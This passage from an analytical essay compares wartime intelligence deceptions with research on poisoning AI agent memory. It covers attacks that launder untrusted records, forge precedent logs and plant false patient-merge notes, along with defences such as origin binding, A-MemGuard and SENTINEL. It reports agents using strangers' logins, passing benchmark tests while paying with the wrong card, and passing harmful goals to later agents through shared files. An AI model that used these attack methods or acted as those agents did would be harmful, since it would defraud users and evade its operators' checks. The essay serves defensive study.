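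*w*ₜ × 0.7 > *w*ₛ × Δ

Dividing by *w*ₛ gives the largest similarity gain that trust can outweigh:

Δ < (*w*ₜ × 0.7) / *w*ₛ

Aegis came with a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, so the margin was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false statements in the test had gained 0.32, more than the margin, so ranking by trust did almost nothing. Accuracy was 0.317 with it and 0.300 without it. Karunanidhi admits that nobody had worked out the margin before choosing the weights.

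Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544. False entries then ranked first for only 2% of questions, down from 100% with no defence. But every untrusted entry in this test was false, so an untrusted label was enough to identify an entry as false. Karunanidhi therefore built two more memory stores in which untrusted entries were not necessarily false. In one, about a fifth of the entries were harmless but untrusted. The other had no false entries, but the true evidence for each question had arrived through an untrusted channel.

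| Contents of the memory | Accuracy without trust ranking | With trust weight 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| False entries untrusted, all others trusted | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| False entries and many harmless ones untrusted | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| No false entries, true evidence untrusted | 0.858 | 0.042 |

The 0.700 result is overly favorable because none of the harmless untrusted entries contained an answer, so pushing untrusted entries down the ranking removed distractions as well as lies. In the last store, the ranking removed the true evidence for all 120 questions. The model usually said it did not know, which is safer than a false answer but makes the memory useless. Real systems will fall somewhere between these cases. Karunanidhi estimates that if a tenth of the evidence arrives through untrusted channels, the higher weight will lose about a tenth of the answers.

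The same weight did not keep out all the false entries, which still made up 8.8% of what the model read in the first store. An untrusted entry has to beat only the fifteenth-best trusted entry to be among the 15 that Aegis retrieves, and one written to match the question sometimes can. Honest evidence from outside isn't written to match the question, so a strong preference for trusted channels can suppress it more thoroughly than it suppresses lies from someone who knows the question. SOE made a similar mistake when it believed Giskes's radios over Dourlein and Ubbink.

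Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many untrusted entries can be retrieved instead of lowering their scores, but has not tested this. The limit would have to be small. With no defence, the three false entries for each question took three of the 15 places. A limit of three would have let them all in, and even a limit of one would probably have let in a false entry, since those matched the question best.

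### Three ways to launder a record

Ranking by trust also depends on the trust label being right. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways an attacker can get a better label for an untrusted record.

An AI agent may obscure where a record came from by summarising it. Louck gives the example of a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever somebody mentions backups. The agent saves the page in its own words, and the memory system files the note as the agent's own. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and the agent finds the note and sends the list. SOE did something similar with the Dutch reports when it wrote in a May 1943 memo that "the sabotage organisation as planned is now complete", with 62 cells and some 420 men. The claim came from German radio messages, but a reader in Whitehall saw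 it in an official British document.

The second way is to plant false text in something that a trusted tool reads, so that the text comes back labeled as the tool's output. For example, a company's genuine document search may return a file that a stranger uploaded.

In the third, the attacker plants the same claim several times so that the copies seem to confirm each other. This defeats any system that counts agreeing entries without checking whether they share an origin.

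### Origin binding

Louck proposes deciding what a record may be used for when it is written. A monitor outside the language model notes the channel the record came through, and that channel determines the record's authority. Text from an untrusted source can never by itself justify a consequential action, such as making a payment, changing settings or sending data out. The AI agent's own notes can inform it but do not authorise such actions. The user and approved tools can authorise them.

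The label then carries over to anything derived from the information. A summary of an untrusted page is also untrusted, however harmless it sounds. If the AI agent passes untrusted text to a tool, the tool's output is untrusted too, even if the tool is on the approved list. The monitor checks only what went into the tool, so it doesn't need to track what happens inside. This approach is cautious and will sometimes mark a sound result as untrusted.

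Before a consequential action, the monitor identifies the value that matters, such as the account to be paid, and checks whether it came from an untrusted record. If it did, the action can go ahead only when two independent trusted sources support the value or the user approves it. The approval covers a specific amount paid to a specific account, and it expires after one use. An attacker therefore can't get the user to approve a harmless payment and then change the recipient.

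Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise a record's authority by passing it through any of the three laundering routes, without approval from a trusted source or the user. The paper has three theorems about this:

- A defence that decides from the text of a record, or from a link to its parent that laundering can erase, is malleable and allows an unsafe action.
- If the system does not fix the origin when it writes the record, it can reach an unsafe action.
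- If it does fix the origin, and raises authority only through independent trusted sources or the user's approval, no unsafe action is possible.

A program tested these claims by checking every state that a small model of the system can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two supporting sources. The check for the third theorem covered 3,270 states. Louck also argues that the result holds for memories of any size, because no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The program checked those steps in the small model, but the argument that size makes no difference is still done by hand.

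The first theorem is useful because it rules out a whole family of defences, no matter how well they are tuned. The third is less surprising than it sounds, because in the model the rule that permits an action is the same as the condition that defines safety, and the attacker cannot change labels. The proof shows that an attacker cannot get round the rule by rewording a record, but not that real software will apply the right labels.

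### Results on eight models

Louck then tested the scheme with eight language models from six companies, using invented tasks in areas such as finance, travel and healthcare. The table gives the share of attacks that led to the harmful action. "Direct" means the planted record kept its original form, and "laundered" is the average over the three routes.

| Defence | Direct | Laundered |
|---|---|---|
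| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the text for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing each record to its parents | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking trust within one session only | 84% | 68% |
| Origin binding | 0% | 0% |

Each laundering route had 192 attempts, so the true rate for origin binding could be as high as about 2%. Origin binding also allowed every genuine action that trusted sources supported. When a genuine request depended on untrusted information and lacked that support, it asked the user first. Nobody has measured how often that would happen in ordinary use, and users who see many such requests may start approving them without reading.

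Origin binding also stopped every attack in several other tests. In one, the AI agent worked through a task over many steps, and without the defence it made the harmful payment or transfer in 61.7% of runs. In another, the records went through Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, and the rate without the defence was 50%. The labels survived the rewriting because the monitor kept them in its own log instead of in the text. When Louck switched off origin binding, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence.

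The comparison with other defences needs some care, because Louck wrote both the benchmark and the versions of the rival defences in it. The 84% for tracking trust within one session is also the same as for no defence, because such systems assume that the memory is clean to begin with and were not designed to protect it.

The models also date from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the newest. These attacks may succeed more or less often against current models. That affects the figures for the undefended AI agent more than the zeros with the monitor, since the monitor blocks the action even if the model attempts it.

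The scheme doesn't prevent biased answers. An AI agent that has stored a false claim about a company can still repeat it to a user who asks for advice, and the user may act on it. Louck's monitor shows where the claim came from but doesn't block it. For an assistant that mostly answers questions, much of the problem Karunanidhi describes remains.

### When the label is wrong from the start

All of Louck's guarantees assume that the monitor labels each channel correctly, which can be difficult in practice. If text came from one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, a monitor that labels text by its channel would probably label it as the user's. Under Louck's rules, the text would then have authority to justify an action. To prevent this, the monitor would need to detect that a link had supplied the text.

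The Englandspiel shows the same weakness. SOE had good reason to label Lauwers's radio as trusted when he landed, but four months later the Germans took it over. A label fixed at the start would still have marked the radio as trusted. SOE needed a rule that lowered the label when the true check was missing. With that rule, making the label follow the information would have been very valuable. The Germans arranged most later landings through radios they already controlled, so doubt about the first radio would have spread to each new one.

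Louck partly allows for this by requiring two trusted sources to support an untrusted value, so that one compromised source isn't enough to approve it. But a false value that comes directly from a compromised trusted tool needs no support. The monitor detects no untrusted record behind it and allows the action.

### MemLineage and the problem of uncertain parents

An earlier defence tries to trace each memory back through its parent entries to find where it came from. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) gives every entry a digital signature that identifies its writer. A signature alone has the same limitation as SOE's cipher, because it proves who wrote the entry but not where the writer got the information. An AI agent that summarises a hostile web page will sign the summary with its own valid key.

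MemLineage therefore also records which older entries the model had in its context when it wrote the new one, and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the result. The new entry gets the lowest trust level of any older entry whose weight is above a threshold. Before a sensitive action, the software checks whether the memories it relies on trace back to untrusted material.

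When no parent is above the threshold, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted, much as SOE accepted messages too garbled to show a check. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker who can make every weight look small can exploit this. An untrusted record can also become trusted without an attacker if it is summarised repeatedly. In one of their test schedules, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each summary, so the fifth summary has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the first four summaries inherit the untrusted label and the fifth is treated as trusted.

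An operator can instead treat uncertain entries as untrusted. When Louck tried this stricter rule on three models, laundering by summary fell from 78% to 0%, but laundering through a trusted tool still worked 74% of the time. The system also blocked every genuine action whose origin was unclear.

Louck's test may be too harsh on MemLineage as it was set up for its main tests. That setup gave full weight to everything in the model's context, so a summary would keep its link to a hostile page even if the wording changed completely. This comes close to Louck's own rule that a summary inherits the label of its source. However, this setup also marks entries as untrusted when the untrusted text had no influence on them.

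The evidence for MemLineage is weaker. Its main test is a scripted simulation in which three attacks always succeed without a defence and never succeed with MemLineage. This checks the defence's logic but provides little evidence about real models. In a trial with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs without MemLineage and in none with it. The trial was too small to rule out a true rate of up to 16% with MemLineage.

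If an untrusted record supplies the account number for a payment and a trusted bill supplies a different one, MemLineage can substitute the number from the bill and continue instead of refusing the payment. In six banking tests with live models, this blocked all the attacks and completed five of the user's tasks, compared with four when it simply refused. The substitution requires a trusted bill, which the researchers supplied in these tests.

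## Cross-checking and the problem of independent sources

A trusted source can be mistaken or captured, so knowing where a record came from doesn't show that it is true. Intelligence staffs therefore also compared records with each other. R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the British Air Ministry in the Second World War, observed that deception gets harder as the target gains channels of information, because the deceiver has to tell the same story through all of them or hope that nobody compares them. He added that, within limits, the more channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the story. An extra channel therefore protects the target only if the deceiver can't control it.

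In *Some Lessons in Intel*, Jones later advised intelligence officers to use more channels and make each one more sophisticated, so that an opponent's false signal may fail to match a genuine one. He also described a channel as a chain of links that process information and pass it on. Two reports can reach a reader by different routes and still depend on the same earlier link.

### The V-1 reports of 1944

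In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1s, pilotless flying bombs, at London from northern France. Before launch, the crews set the distance each bomb would fly before diving. To correct the setting, they needed to know where earlier bombs had landed. They were aiming at Tower Bridge, but many bombs fell several kilometres short, in south-east London. German intelligence asked Garbo and other double agents to report where and when the bombs came down.

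The double agents could not refuse to answer without losing the Germans' trust. Accurate answers would have helped the Germans correct their aim, and German aerial photographs of the reported locations might have exposed invented ones. Jones, according to his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978), proposed that the agents report the locations of real explosions in the north and west of the city, but with the times of bombs that had fallen short.

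Suppose one bomb fell at 2:00 in Dulwich, south of the Thames, and another at 2:30 in Hampstead, to the north. A double agent would report an explosion in Hampstead at 2:00, and a photograph would show real damage there. But the launch crew would match the time to the first bomb, conclude that it had flown more than ten kilometres further than it had, and shorten the range. Herbert Morrison, the home secretary, objected to endangering some districts to spare others, but officials began the deception anyway.

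The Germans had a source that the British didn't control. They had fitted some V-1s with radio transmitters, and ground stations took bearings on the signals to work out where the bombs came down. The bearings correctly showed that the bombs were falling short. Colonel Max Wachtel, who commanded the launching regiment, found that the bearings disagreed with the spies' reports. He decided that the radio method must be at fault, because his superiors had assured him that the spies were reliable.

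Photographs might have settled the question, but by Jones's account the Luftwaffe took none of London between January 1941 and September 1944. By then the Allies had overrun the launching sites in northern France. With no recent pictures for comparison, the Germans would also have struggled to tell V-1 damage from that of earlier raids.

Wachtel had some reason to trust the spies over the bearings, since bearings taken from across the Channel contain errors and several spies agreed with each other. But the same British committee ran all the spies under the Double-Cross System, so the reports he thought were independent came from a single source.

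The effect of the deception is harder to estimate. The bombs kept falling short on average, and one later calculation suggests that casualties might have been 50% higher if Wachtel had believed the transmitters. V-1s killed about 6,000 people in Britain, so that would mean roughly 3,000 more deaths. The estimate assumes that he would have corrected the range accurately and that the widely scattered bombs would have shifted towards the centre. The bombs were falling short before the double agents sent any reports, so the deception at most kept the Germans from correcting their own mistake.

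### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Sources can agree on an error even when nobody is trying to deceive. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 metres away. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake in testimony to a US House committee that July.

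The CIA had the correct street address for the headquarters, but an officer located the wrong building on a map by comparing the address with the numbering on other streets. That method can lead a soldier to roughly the right area but is far too imprecise for aiming a bomb.

Reviewers then checked the target against military and intelligence databases, which should have shown whether it was off limits. But the embassy had moved in 1996, and although American officials had visited it since, nobody had entered the new location in any of the databases the reviewers checked. Satellite images of the building showed no flag or other sign that it was an embassy. An intelligence officer questioned whether the planners had the right building and telephoned colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead.

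Checking a second or third database added nothing, because none of them listed the embassy at that location. The reviewers also took the absence of a warning as evidence that the target was valid. But a missing entry is evidence that no embassy is at a location only if someone would have recorded an embassy there.

The Chinese government rejected the American explanation, and some newspapers later reported that the strike was deliberate, which American officials denied. If Tenet's account is right, the databases failed as a check in the same way Wachtel's spies did, although nobody had tampered with them.

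### The arithmetic of dependent sources

Suppose three sources each report that a claim is true. Each would do so with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so one report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the sources make their errors independently, three reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A reader who initially gave the claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, would now give it about 94%.

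Now suppose there is a 10% chance that, when the claim is false, one hostile hand controls all three sources and makes them all support it. The chance of three agreeing reports on a false claim becomes

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.1072

The chance of three agreeing reports on a true claim is still 0.8³ = 0.512. The factor is therefore 0.512 / 0.1072, or about 4.8, and the same reader ends up giving the claim a probability of about 54%. Even a 1% chance of common control would cut the original factor from 64 to about 29.

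| Agreeing sources | Factor if independent | Factor with a 10% chance of common control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 64 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.3 |

The factor cannot exceed 10 however many such sources agree, because the chance that they all support a true claim is at most 1 and the chance that they all support a false one is at least 0.1. With these error rates, the factor peaks at three sources and then falls. Five honest sources that are each wrong a fifth of the time will all support a true claim only about a third of the time, while a deceiver can make them agree every time. Perfect agreement can therefore be a reason for suspicion, just as the lack of coding mistakes in the captured Dutch operators' messages made Leo Marks suspicious.

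The calculation assumes that the deceiver controls either all the sources or none, and that controlled sources always support the false claim. It also assumes that uncontrolled sources err independently, and that all of them report normally when the claim is true. A deceiver who controlled only one or two of the three sources would do less damage. The same arithmetic applies to honest mistakes if the 10% is the chance that the sources share a gap, as the databases did in Belgrade.

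A source that the deceiver can't reach is worth more than any number of sources that he might control. A fourth source of this kind, with the same error rates, raises the factor from 4.8 to about 19 if it agrees with the others and lowers it to 1.2 if it disagrees. Wachtel was in roughly the second situation, since the transmitters contradicted several spies. If he counted three spies as independent and trusted the transmitters as much as any one spy, the factor was still 64 / 4 = 16 in the spies' favour. Allowing a 10% chance of common control would have left the evidence almost evenly balanced and given him a reason to test the transmitters before dismissing them.

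### How A-MemGuard compares memories

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar comparison into agent memory, checking the reasoning that each memory leads to against the others instead of comparing the memories' text. One example is an entry that tells the AI agent to put urgent-looking emails first. The entry looks sensible by itself and does harm only when the urgent-looking email is a fraud.

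When a request arrives, the software retrieves several related memories, normally four in the tests. The language model explains separately how each memory bears on the request, and the software reduces each explanation to a chain of linked items. It scores how far each chain departs from the others and drops any memory whose score is above a threshold. It keeps the rejected chains in a separate store of "lessons". Before the AI agent acts, it compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles a past mistake.

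According to the paper's abstract, this defence cuts attack success by more than 95%. That matches the results for one measure in an AI agent that handles medical records, the rate at which it retrieved poisoned entries, which fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish fell less, from 100% to 36% with one retrieval method and to 6–13% with another. On a question-answering task, success fell from 28–54% to 18–43%. When the attacker had no access to the memory and planted entries by asking ordinary-looking questions, the defence reduced success from about 67% to about 25%.

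On ordinary work, the defence lowered accuracy on medical records in three of four set-ups, by as much as 12 percentage points, but raised accuracy on question answering in three of four. Other defences that Wei and colleagues tested usually did worse.

The check worked better when it had more memories to compare. In one set-up, attacks succeeded from start to finish 42% of the time with two memories, 36% with four and 4% with eight. But *MEMSAD* (2026) points out that each request takes more computation as more memories are retrieved, because every memory needs its own explanation. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer defence that looks for memories that behave oddly when software slightly disturbs their vectors. It ran up to 2.13 times as fast as A-MemGuard and used up to 37.7% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes.

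Retrieving more memories helps only if the extra ones are genuine. Wei and colleagues assume that most stored memories are genuine, which is reasonable if an attacker can plant only a few entries and the search does not favour the planted ones.

### FARMA and forged precedents

FARMA, an attack that Karamchandani and colleagues published in July 2026, breaks this assumption. The attacker starts with three forged logs of safety checks that never took place, then adds more (ten in the tests), each citing the growing number of earlier runs as precedent. A search that returns four or even eight entries can then turn up only forgeries. Because they all lead to the same reasoning, a genuine entry would be the outlier.

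Each test had 50 trials. An attack counted as successful only if the agent behaved safely on the same task with an empty memory and did what the attacker wanted after the forged entries were added. Against the medical records agent, FARMA succeeded every time on three language models, whether or not A-MemGuard was running. A version of A-MemGuard that uses a language model as judge did no better than a cheaper version that uses fixed rules.

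This is a severe test of a consensus defence, and perhaps an unfair one. If the poisoned runs also began with an empty memory, as the comparison suggests, the forgeries had few or no genuine entries to outnumber. An AI agent that had been running for a long time would have real logs of its own, so the attacker might need more forged entries. Those would take little computation to produce, because FARMA generates them from templates without using a language model.

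The FARMA attack succeeded less often when the AI agent had other evidence. A question-answering agent could also see two retrieved passages, and a shopping agent could also see three product listings. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 52% of the question-answering trials and 48% of the shopping trials. With A-MemGuard, those rates fell to 46% and 38%, but these small improvements could be due to chance. Jones's observation would lead us to expect the larger gap between these results and the 100% for medical records, since the attacker had not written the passages or the listings. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

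### SENTINEL and the attacker who knows it

Karamchandani and colleagues also built a defence, SENTINEL, which inspects an entry before storing it. Four simple filters look for suspicious words and untrusted origins. FARMA gets past them because it avoids the words and falsely labels its entries as the AI agent's own. The part that stops it is a fifth filter, the Reasoning Guard, which scores an entry on five signs of forgery:

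- It reads like an internal log but comes from outside.
- It claims more earlier runs than the memory contains.
- It is full of stock phrases about established practice.
- It claims a perfect record over many runs.
- It opens with one of the formulas typical of forged logs.

Each of the five signs adds up to 0.2 to an entry's score, and the filter rejects entries that score above 0.5, so an entry must show at least three signs to be rejected. With SENTINEL running, FARMA never succeeded against the medical or shopping agents and succeeded in 6% of trials against the question-answering agent. SENTINEL raised no false alarms on 326 genuine entries. When the researchers removed the Reasoning Guard, FARMA again succeeded every time.

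Only the second sign compares an entry's claim with a fact outside the entry, and it works only if the first forgeries are caught. Each later FARMA entry claims as many earlier runs as there are forged entries already in the store, so if those entries were accepted, the number will match.

The other signs rely on the wording or on a label that FARMA forges. The researchers chose the list of stock phrases by studying FARMA's templates, so an attacker who has read the list can use other words. Karamchandani and colleagues leave an attacker with full knowledge of the system to future work, but they tested a version of FARMA designed to paraphrase around SENTINEL's patterns. In this preliminary test, the Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection. The low attack success rates against SENTINEL therefore apply only to an attacker who has not adapted to it.

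### MAFIA and the cost of dropping outliers

An attacker can also plant very few memories and still outvote the genuine ones. *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack by an ordinary user of an AI agent whose memory is shared between users. The attacker first asks harmless questions that lead the agent to reveal what sort of requests it has stored. The attacker then submits similar questions, each with a brief note stating, as if it were a fact about the database, that one patient's records belong to another. The agent stores its answers, and when somebody later asks about the first patient, it looks up the second.

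In the medical test, the memory held 5,842 genuine records and 90 planted ones, so about 1.5% were planted. For one pair of patients, however, an average of 2.6 of the four records retrieved for a later question were planted. Planted records can therefore be the majority of those A-MemGuard compares, even when they are a small share of the whole memory.

Chen and colleagues ran A-MemGuard's published code on 103 questions for each of nine pairs of patients. On average, it flagged 75.6% of the planted records that the search returned (range 72% to 81%), but also 44.9% of the genuine ones (range 41% to 48%). A flag therefore multiplied the odds that a record was planted by only about 1.7 (0.756 / 0.449). An operator who deleted every flagged record would soon lose many of the genuine records.

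If most of the records were planted, the genuine ones would look like outliers, which may explain some of the false alarms. But A-MemGuard flagged genuine records about as often in tests of an older attack, whose planted records filled only about two of the four places for the same pair of patients. The language model that judged the chains may have been too prone to treat this kind of record as suspect. Chen and colleagues measured how often A-MemGuard flagged records, not how often the attack still succeeded afterwards, so their results can't be compared directly with the success rates that Wei and colleagues reported.

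Chen and colleagues specifically told a language model to look for planted notes claiming that two patient numbers belong together. The model flagged every planted version they tried, but it also flagged all 24 genuine records of merged patient files, because those contain the same claim. To tell them apart, the AI agent would have to consult a source the attacker could not write to, such as the hospital's own list of mergers.

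### Signs of a common writer

The two attacks succeed because a vote counts records, even when one person has written most of them. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das present software that checks whether the entries returned by a search share a writer, arrived in a burst or came from the same context. If these signs are strong, the software treats the group as a coordinated attack without consulting a language model. If they are unclear, a language model judges the entries.

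The median share of attacks detected rose from 30% to 100% across 48 combinations of language model, search method and data set, and 12 kinds of attack, while calls to the judging model fell by about two-thirds. Deshmukh and Das set the threshold so that the false alarm rate should average no more than about 8%, if later genuine traffic resembles the sample they used to set it.

The method resembles asking whether Wachtel's spies had all reported through the same controller. It has the same weakness, since a careful deceiver hides signs of a shared source. MI5 gave Garbo's invented sub-agents different homes, jobs and opinions. An attacker can likewise use several accounts and plant entries weeks apart, although this takes longer and gives the defender more chances to notice.

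Genuine records can also mislead as a group if somebody controls which ones survive. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a fixed set of past experiences and changed only which ones the agents kept or, in another test, the order in which they absorbed them. Either change could make the agents behave badly, though none of the experiences was false. Comparing the surviving records won't reveal what is missing, and the defences that Pan and colleagues tried gave incomplete protection.

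### Requiring two independent sources

Under Louck's origin-binding scheme, an agent can act on a detail from an untrusted record, such as the account for a payment, only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves it. The number of other memories that agree with the detail makes no difference. A company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank would be enough, but ten copies of the same web page would not count as even one trusted source.

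The rule also lets an AI agent use outside information. When Louck removed the rule and blocked every action that relied on an untrusted detail, no attack succeeded, but the agents completed 77% of their legitimate tasks instead of 96%.

An operator can require more than two sources. Louck tested requirements of one to four, with one to four trusted sources available. An action went ahead automatically if it had enough sources, and otherwise the AI agent had to ask the user. Raising the requirement from two to three therefore means the user must also approve any payment that has only two sources. Nobody has measured how often routine actions have two or three independent trusted sources, so the burden on users in ordinary work is unknown.

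None of the 18 attacks in this test succeeded at any setting, even when one source was enough, because the attacker controlled no trusted sources. The test therefore shows the drawbacks of requiring more sources but not the added protection. Louck tested that protection separately by letting the attacker take over trusted sources. When two sources were required, attacks failed with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two. Requiring three sources stopped them again.

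Louck recommends two sources for routine actions that can be undone. Large payments, permission changes and bulk data transfers need more sources, and the most serious actions need fresh approval from the user.

Adding trusted sources does little if they share a weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each source has a 1% chance of being compromised. If the sources are independent, an attacker has a 0.01% chance of controlling both of two sources and a 0.0001% chance of controlling all three of three. If there is also a 0.1% chance that one break-in gives the attacker every source, those figures become about 0.11% and 0.10%. The third source therefore improves security a hundredfold when the sources are independent and hardly at all when they share a weakness, though it interrupts the user just as often in both cases.

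### Establishing that sources are independent

Louck treats two sources as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, are run by different organisations, and do not draw on the same data further back. The monitor records who runs each source and counts sources under the same control as one. In the test with two compromised sources that shared a provider, 67% of attacks succeeded against a monitor that only counted sources, and none succeeded against one that checked for a shared provider.

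The monitor can only act on connections that someone has specified. Louck suggests mapping each source's dependencies and asking suppliers to certify them. That would expose two services that buy their data from the same company, but some connections arise later. Suppose a clerk receives an email with a supplier's new bank details and enters them in both the supplier register and the accounts system. Different companies may run the two systems, and both may be secure, but they now agree because of one email. To discover this, the operator would have to trace the account number in each system back to that email. A telephone call to a number already on file for the supplier would be a better second source, because the sender of the email could not have supplied that number.

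The error in the Belgrade databases would have been harder to catch this way, because they all lacked the same entry, and a missing entry has no origin to trace. An operator can test for such gaps by checking whether each source includes a known recent change, such as another embassy's move. If several sources still have the old information, the operator should count them as one source on any question where outdated information matters.

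## Compartmentation: limiting what one false record can reach

Some false records will pass checks on their origin and their consistency with other records. Compartmentation, or dividing up information and access, limits how far they can spread. Armies used it mostly for secrecy, since a captured officer can't reveal a plan he never saw. It can also keep a breach in one part from corrupting the others. A service can achieve one of these purposes while failing at the other.

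### Spies sent to a spy the British controlled

The Abwehr failed at the second purpose in Britain. Tavares describes how Arthur Owens, whom the British codenamed Snow, offered his services to MI5 and became a double agent. The Abwehr came to trust him, gave him a secret transmitter and told the spies it sent later to go to him for help. He handed them over to MI5. Of the 21 spies the Abwehr sent ahead of its planned invasion, 20 surrendered or were captured, and the other killed himself.

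The instruction was appealing because new arrivals needed help, but it made each spy's safety depend on one man. If each of the 21 had an 80% chance of failing without the instruction (an invented number), about four would probably have stayed free, and the chance of all 21 failing would be under 1%. A single free spy could have sent reports that contradicted the controlled ones. Tavares also blames general incompetence in the Abwehr, so the true failure rate may have been much higher than 80%.

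### When division hides a deception

Too much division also helps a deceiver. The Abwehr competed with the SS security office and with Foreign Armies West, and Tavares thinks their rivalry often hindered German intelligence "to the point of uselessness". The Abwehr knew how it had recruited its spies, while Foreign Armies West kept the order of battle. An officer with access to both agencies' records could have listed the units that only spies had reported, then checked whether those spies had a contact in common.

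There is no proof that a single service would have done this. The SS completed its takeover of the Abwehr about a week before Garbo's message about the Pas-de-Calais, and the Germans still believed the message. But a week was hardly long enough to combine the files, so this is weak evidence of what a properly merged service could have found.

SOE's Dutch section, SOE's head of codes and MI6 each held a different sign that the Germans were running captured radios in the Englandspiel. Together, the signs were more damning than any one alone. But the division of information explains only part of the intelligence failure, because the head of codes did report his suspicions.

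In Britain, by contrast, a section of MI5 called B1A ran the double agents, and the Twenty Committee coordinated between B1A, MI6 and the intelligence branches of the armed services. Each service could object to a report that would give away a real operation, and the committee could see whether two agents' stories clashed. The few people who knew about the whole system saw all of its traffic, so one traitor on the committee could have exposed every double agent at once.

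### What happens when users share a memory

Companies that run AI agents for many people face the same choice. A shared memory lets an agent use what it learned from everyone, but it can bring one person's records into another person's task.

So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, measured the two kinds of failure separately. They put 763 logins from 99 simulated users into one store and searched it for notes relevant to each task. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, the top five notes included another user's login. Other ways of writing and searching the notes gave rates from 29% to nearly 100%, and only a separate store for each user brought the rate to zero.

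The shared store was therefore almost useless for keeping secrets, but the AI agents rarely acted on what they saw. The model DeepSeek Flash used another person's login in none of 60 tasks when the notes described past sessions, and in three when the notes presented the login as a fact about the current user.

The danger rose sharply when the user's own login was missing. When So and colleagues replaced it with somebody else's and presented that as the user's record, all seven models they tested used the wrong login in at least 28 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 runs. In one run, an AI agent bought earbuds with a stranger's saved card and passed all nine of the benchmark's success tests, because the tests did not check whose account had paid. Misuse almost stopped when the researchers put the user's own login back beside the wrong one.

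Naming the owner in each note also reduced misuse, from 92 cases to 1 in 305 matched pairs of runs. However, much of the misuse returned when a note named the wrong owner. The system therefore has to take the name from its own record of who was logged in. Otherwise, an attacker who can write the owner's name can pass off a note as someone else's.

A shared memory can also spread one user's harmless habit to people it doesn't suit. In *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one user of a medical database tells the AI agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this and later gives a wrong count to a user who meant the calendar year. Such habits changed the results of 57% to 71% of later tasks, depending on the data. Yang and colleagues wrote the habits by hand and paired them with related tasks, so ordinary users would probably see lower rates.

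They then had a language model remove personal conventions from each record before storing it. This cut contamination from 57% to 6% in a simulated Slack workspace, where the memory held only conversation. Contamination fell less in two medical databases, from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. There, the cleaning removed the sentence that explained a convention but left the stored program code that applied it, and the AI agent copied the code.

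### Permissions that one route ignores

Most shared stores have permissions that set who may read or change each entry. These work only if the software checks them for every method of access. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them help to make. It kept each customer's data separate from other customers' data. Within one customer's data, though, an AI agent could read an entry without permission by requesting it by its identifier. The company fixed this during the study.

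AgentMemory, another product, failed a test of isolation between users in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026). A later report found that one of AgentMemory's search routes left out the filter that should have limited results to one AI agent. Separate stores for each user are safer, because a search without the filter can then return only one user's data.

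AI agents can also affect each other without a shared store. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes two robots, Alice and Bob, whose actions came from a single call to a language model. Text planted in Alice's observations made Bob misbehave in all five runs of one test and three of five in another. Separate calls stopped the spread, even though the robots still shared a planner and a memory, but did not protect a robot from text planted in its own observations. Five runs are too few to give a reliable rate.

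Closing one route may move the problem to another. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents harmful goals, and the agents saved those goals in memory for later agents to pursue. When the researchers switched off the memory, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

### What a divided memory loses

Separate stores make each AI agent learn things that others have already learned. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with four language models in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. Their system, ShareMem, pools experience of how to do a task but keeps each user's preferences private. Pooling raised the share of correct steps on web tasks by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over the same system without it. The gain on tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings was 1.25 to 2.46 points.

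These gains are modest, and the web test favoured sharing because it removed each user's own experience of the website in question. Sharing helped most when a user had little relevant experience. Average success was lower than with ShareMem when preferences were pooled as well, for every model and on both the booking tasks and a coding test.

ShareMem's gains come from shared procedures, but these are not the safest entries to share, because a false step in a procedure can steer every task that reuses it. The stored code that Yang and colleagues could not clean was also a procedure. Hu and colleagues did not include an attacker in these tests. An operator who wants the few extra points therefore has to inspect procedures more carefully than other entries before letting them leave one user's store.

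### How FIDES and CaMeL isolate untrusted text

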